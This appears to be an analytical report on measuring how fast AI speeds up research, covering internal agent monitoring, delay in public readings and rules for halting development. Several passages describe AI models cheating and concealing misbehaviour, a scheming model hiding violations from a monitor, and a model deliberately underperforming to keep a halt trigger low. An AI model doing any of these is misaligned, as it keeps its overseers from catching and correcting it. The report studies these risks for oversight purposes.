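Records of what AI agents do inside a company are more direct evidence about the upper edge. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the over one billion decisions that month. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

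A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour. METR faced the same ambiguity with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

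A developer can test its monitor by planting known violations. If the monitor catches 90% of the planted violations and also finds nine real ones, the developer might estimate that there were ten real ones in total. But this assumes that real violations are as easy to find as planted ones, and a scheming model would try to make its violations harder to find.

### The missing measure of alignment research

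No one has published an equivalent of METR's figure of 1.9 for alignment research. The informal poll of alignment managers implied a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.3, but it dates from late 2025, before the recent acceleration.

Anthropic publishes how much computing power goes to safety. In one week in July 2026, safety used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. This may mean that safety researchers rely on AI agents more heavily than their colleagues. But computing power is only an input to research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic warns safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

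Cotra would also like companies to report how much human labour, AI labour and further training they devote to safety. These figures would show whether a company was carrying out its plan to redirect AI labour, but not whether the labour was producing anything.

A group could measure S by giving similar alignment projects to teams with and without the newest model. It would count the time people spend checking the work, and experts would grade the results without knowing which teams had the model. This would be slow, and the experts might disagree about conceptual research, so the group could start with empirical projects, which are easier to grade, and report each kind of work separately.

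### What delay costs

By the time a reading becomes public, the developer may have a much stronger model than the one that was measured. *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of AI's time horizons at roughly four months. If ability doubles every *T* months, a reading that is *m* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*m*/*T*).

| Age of the reading | Ability doubles every four months | Ability doubles every three months |
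|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times too low | 1.3 times too low |
| 3 months | 1.7 times too low | 2 times too low |
| 6 months | 2.8 times too low | 4 times too low |
| 12 months | 8 times too low | 16 times too low |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and was published on 5 November. If ability doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 between those dates.

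Regular reporting would help. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, because they can use a powerful model for research long before they release it. Such reports could reveal changes like the one in METR's assessment, where adding newer, unreleased models raised the acceleration from 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

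A developer also has to allow for the time it takes to respond. Suppose it wants to stop before its models reach a 40-hour horizon, its readings are three months old, and it needs three more months to agree on a halt and carry it out. It would then have to act on a reading of about 14 hours, which METR's tasks can still measure. With a 100-hour limit, it would have to act at about 35 hours, which is beyond what those tasks can measure.

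At the lower limit, if a group learns three months late that AI can run its safety tests, it loses a quarter of a 12-month crunch time.

### Who can see the indicators

| Indicator | Early or late | Developer | Outside evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Early | Yes | If given access to the model | Once someone publishes it |
| Share of research AI leads | Fairly early | Yes | With access to work records | Company's summary |
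| Human interventions | Fairly early | Yes | With access to work records | Company's summary |
| Code AI writes and reviews | Fairly late | Yes | With access to the code base | Only if the company reports it |
| Pace of capabilities progress | Late | Yes | With deep access | Conclusions, but little of the evidence |
| Speed-up of alignment research | Early or late, depending on the work | If it runs the trials | If the developer shares them | No regular figure |

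Developers have the most evidence but also have reasons to withhold it. Cotra points out that a company reporting fast progress invites competitors to copy it, while one reporting slow progress may lose investors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more "detailed information" about how AI had sped up its work. In November, Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

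Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. His concern is reasonable, because publishing how a company sped up its research could bring the upper edge nearer. But withholding the details leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

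Cotra suggests that companies could send figures to a third party that publishes only an industry total, but there are so few companies that outsiders might guess each one's figures. She thinks informing governments is better than informing nobody, but she prefers publication. A small government team might not interpret the evidence quickly or persuade others to act on it. If the data were public, a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan could examine it and publicly change his mind.

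### What a usable rule would contain

A rule for entering the band has to specify a kind of alignment work, a configuration and a value of k. For example, it might allow a developer to rely on AI for running experiments once a trial has shown a speed-up of at least 2 with the usual checks in place. The developer should use the low end of the estimate, because otherwise it may plan around help it won't get. If the estimated speed-up is 2.5 with a range of 1.6 to 3.4, the AI does not yet qualify, because 1.6 is below 2.

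To decide whether a model has left the band, the developer should use the high end of the range for its estimated time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual estimate of 11.3 hours is below a 20-hour limit, but the top of its range, 40 hours, would exceed it. The rule would also need separate triggers for dangers that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as biological weapons, and for failures of monitoring or security.

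The rule should also state what happens when a test gives no usable result. The range of 13 to 11,400 hours is too wide to be useful, and a developer that wanted to continue could choose whichever number suited it. A safer default is to keep the model under the restrictions for the more dangerous case until someone has a better test. The rule would then have to specify what evidence would justify lifting them, or a temporary halt could become permanent by accident.

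Once a number can trigger a halt, people have a reason to keep it low. A company could rate more of its tasks as "collaborates" instead of "leads", and a scheming model could deliberately underperform. Fixed definitions and outside testers would reduce biased ratings more than deliberate underperformance.

Finally, someone has to settle disagreements between the developer and an outside evaluator. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly passed the company's early warning threshold. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If the developer always decides, the evaluator can warn but can't force a halt. A rule could instead treat an early warning threshold as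 passed whenever the evaluator thinks it plausibly has been, and require a full halt only on stronger evidence.
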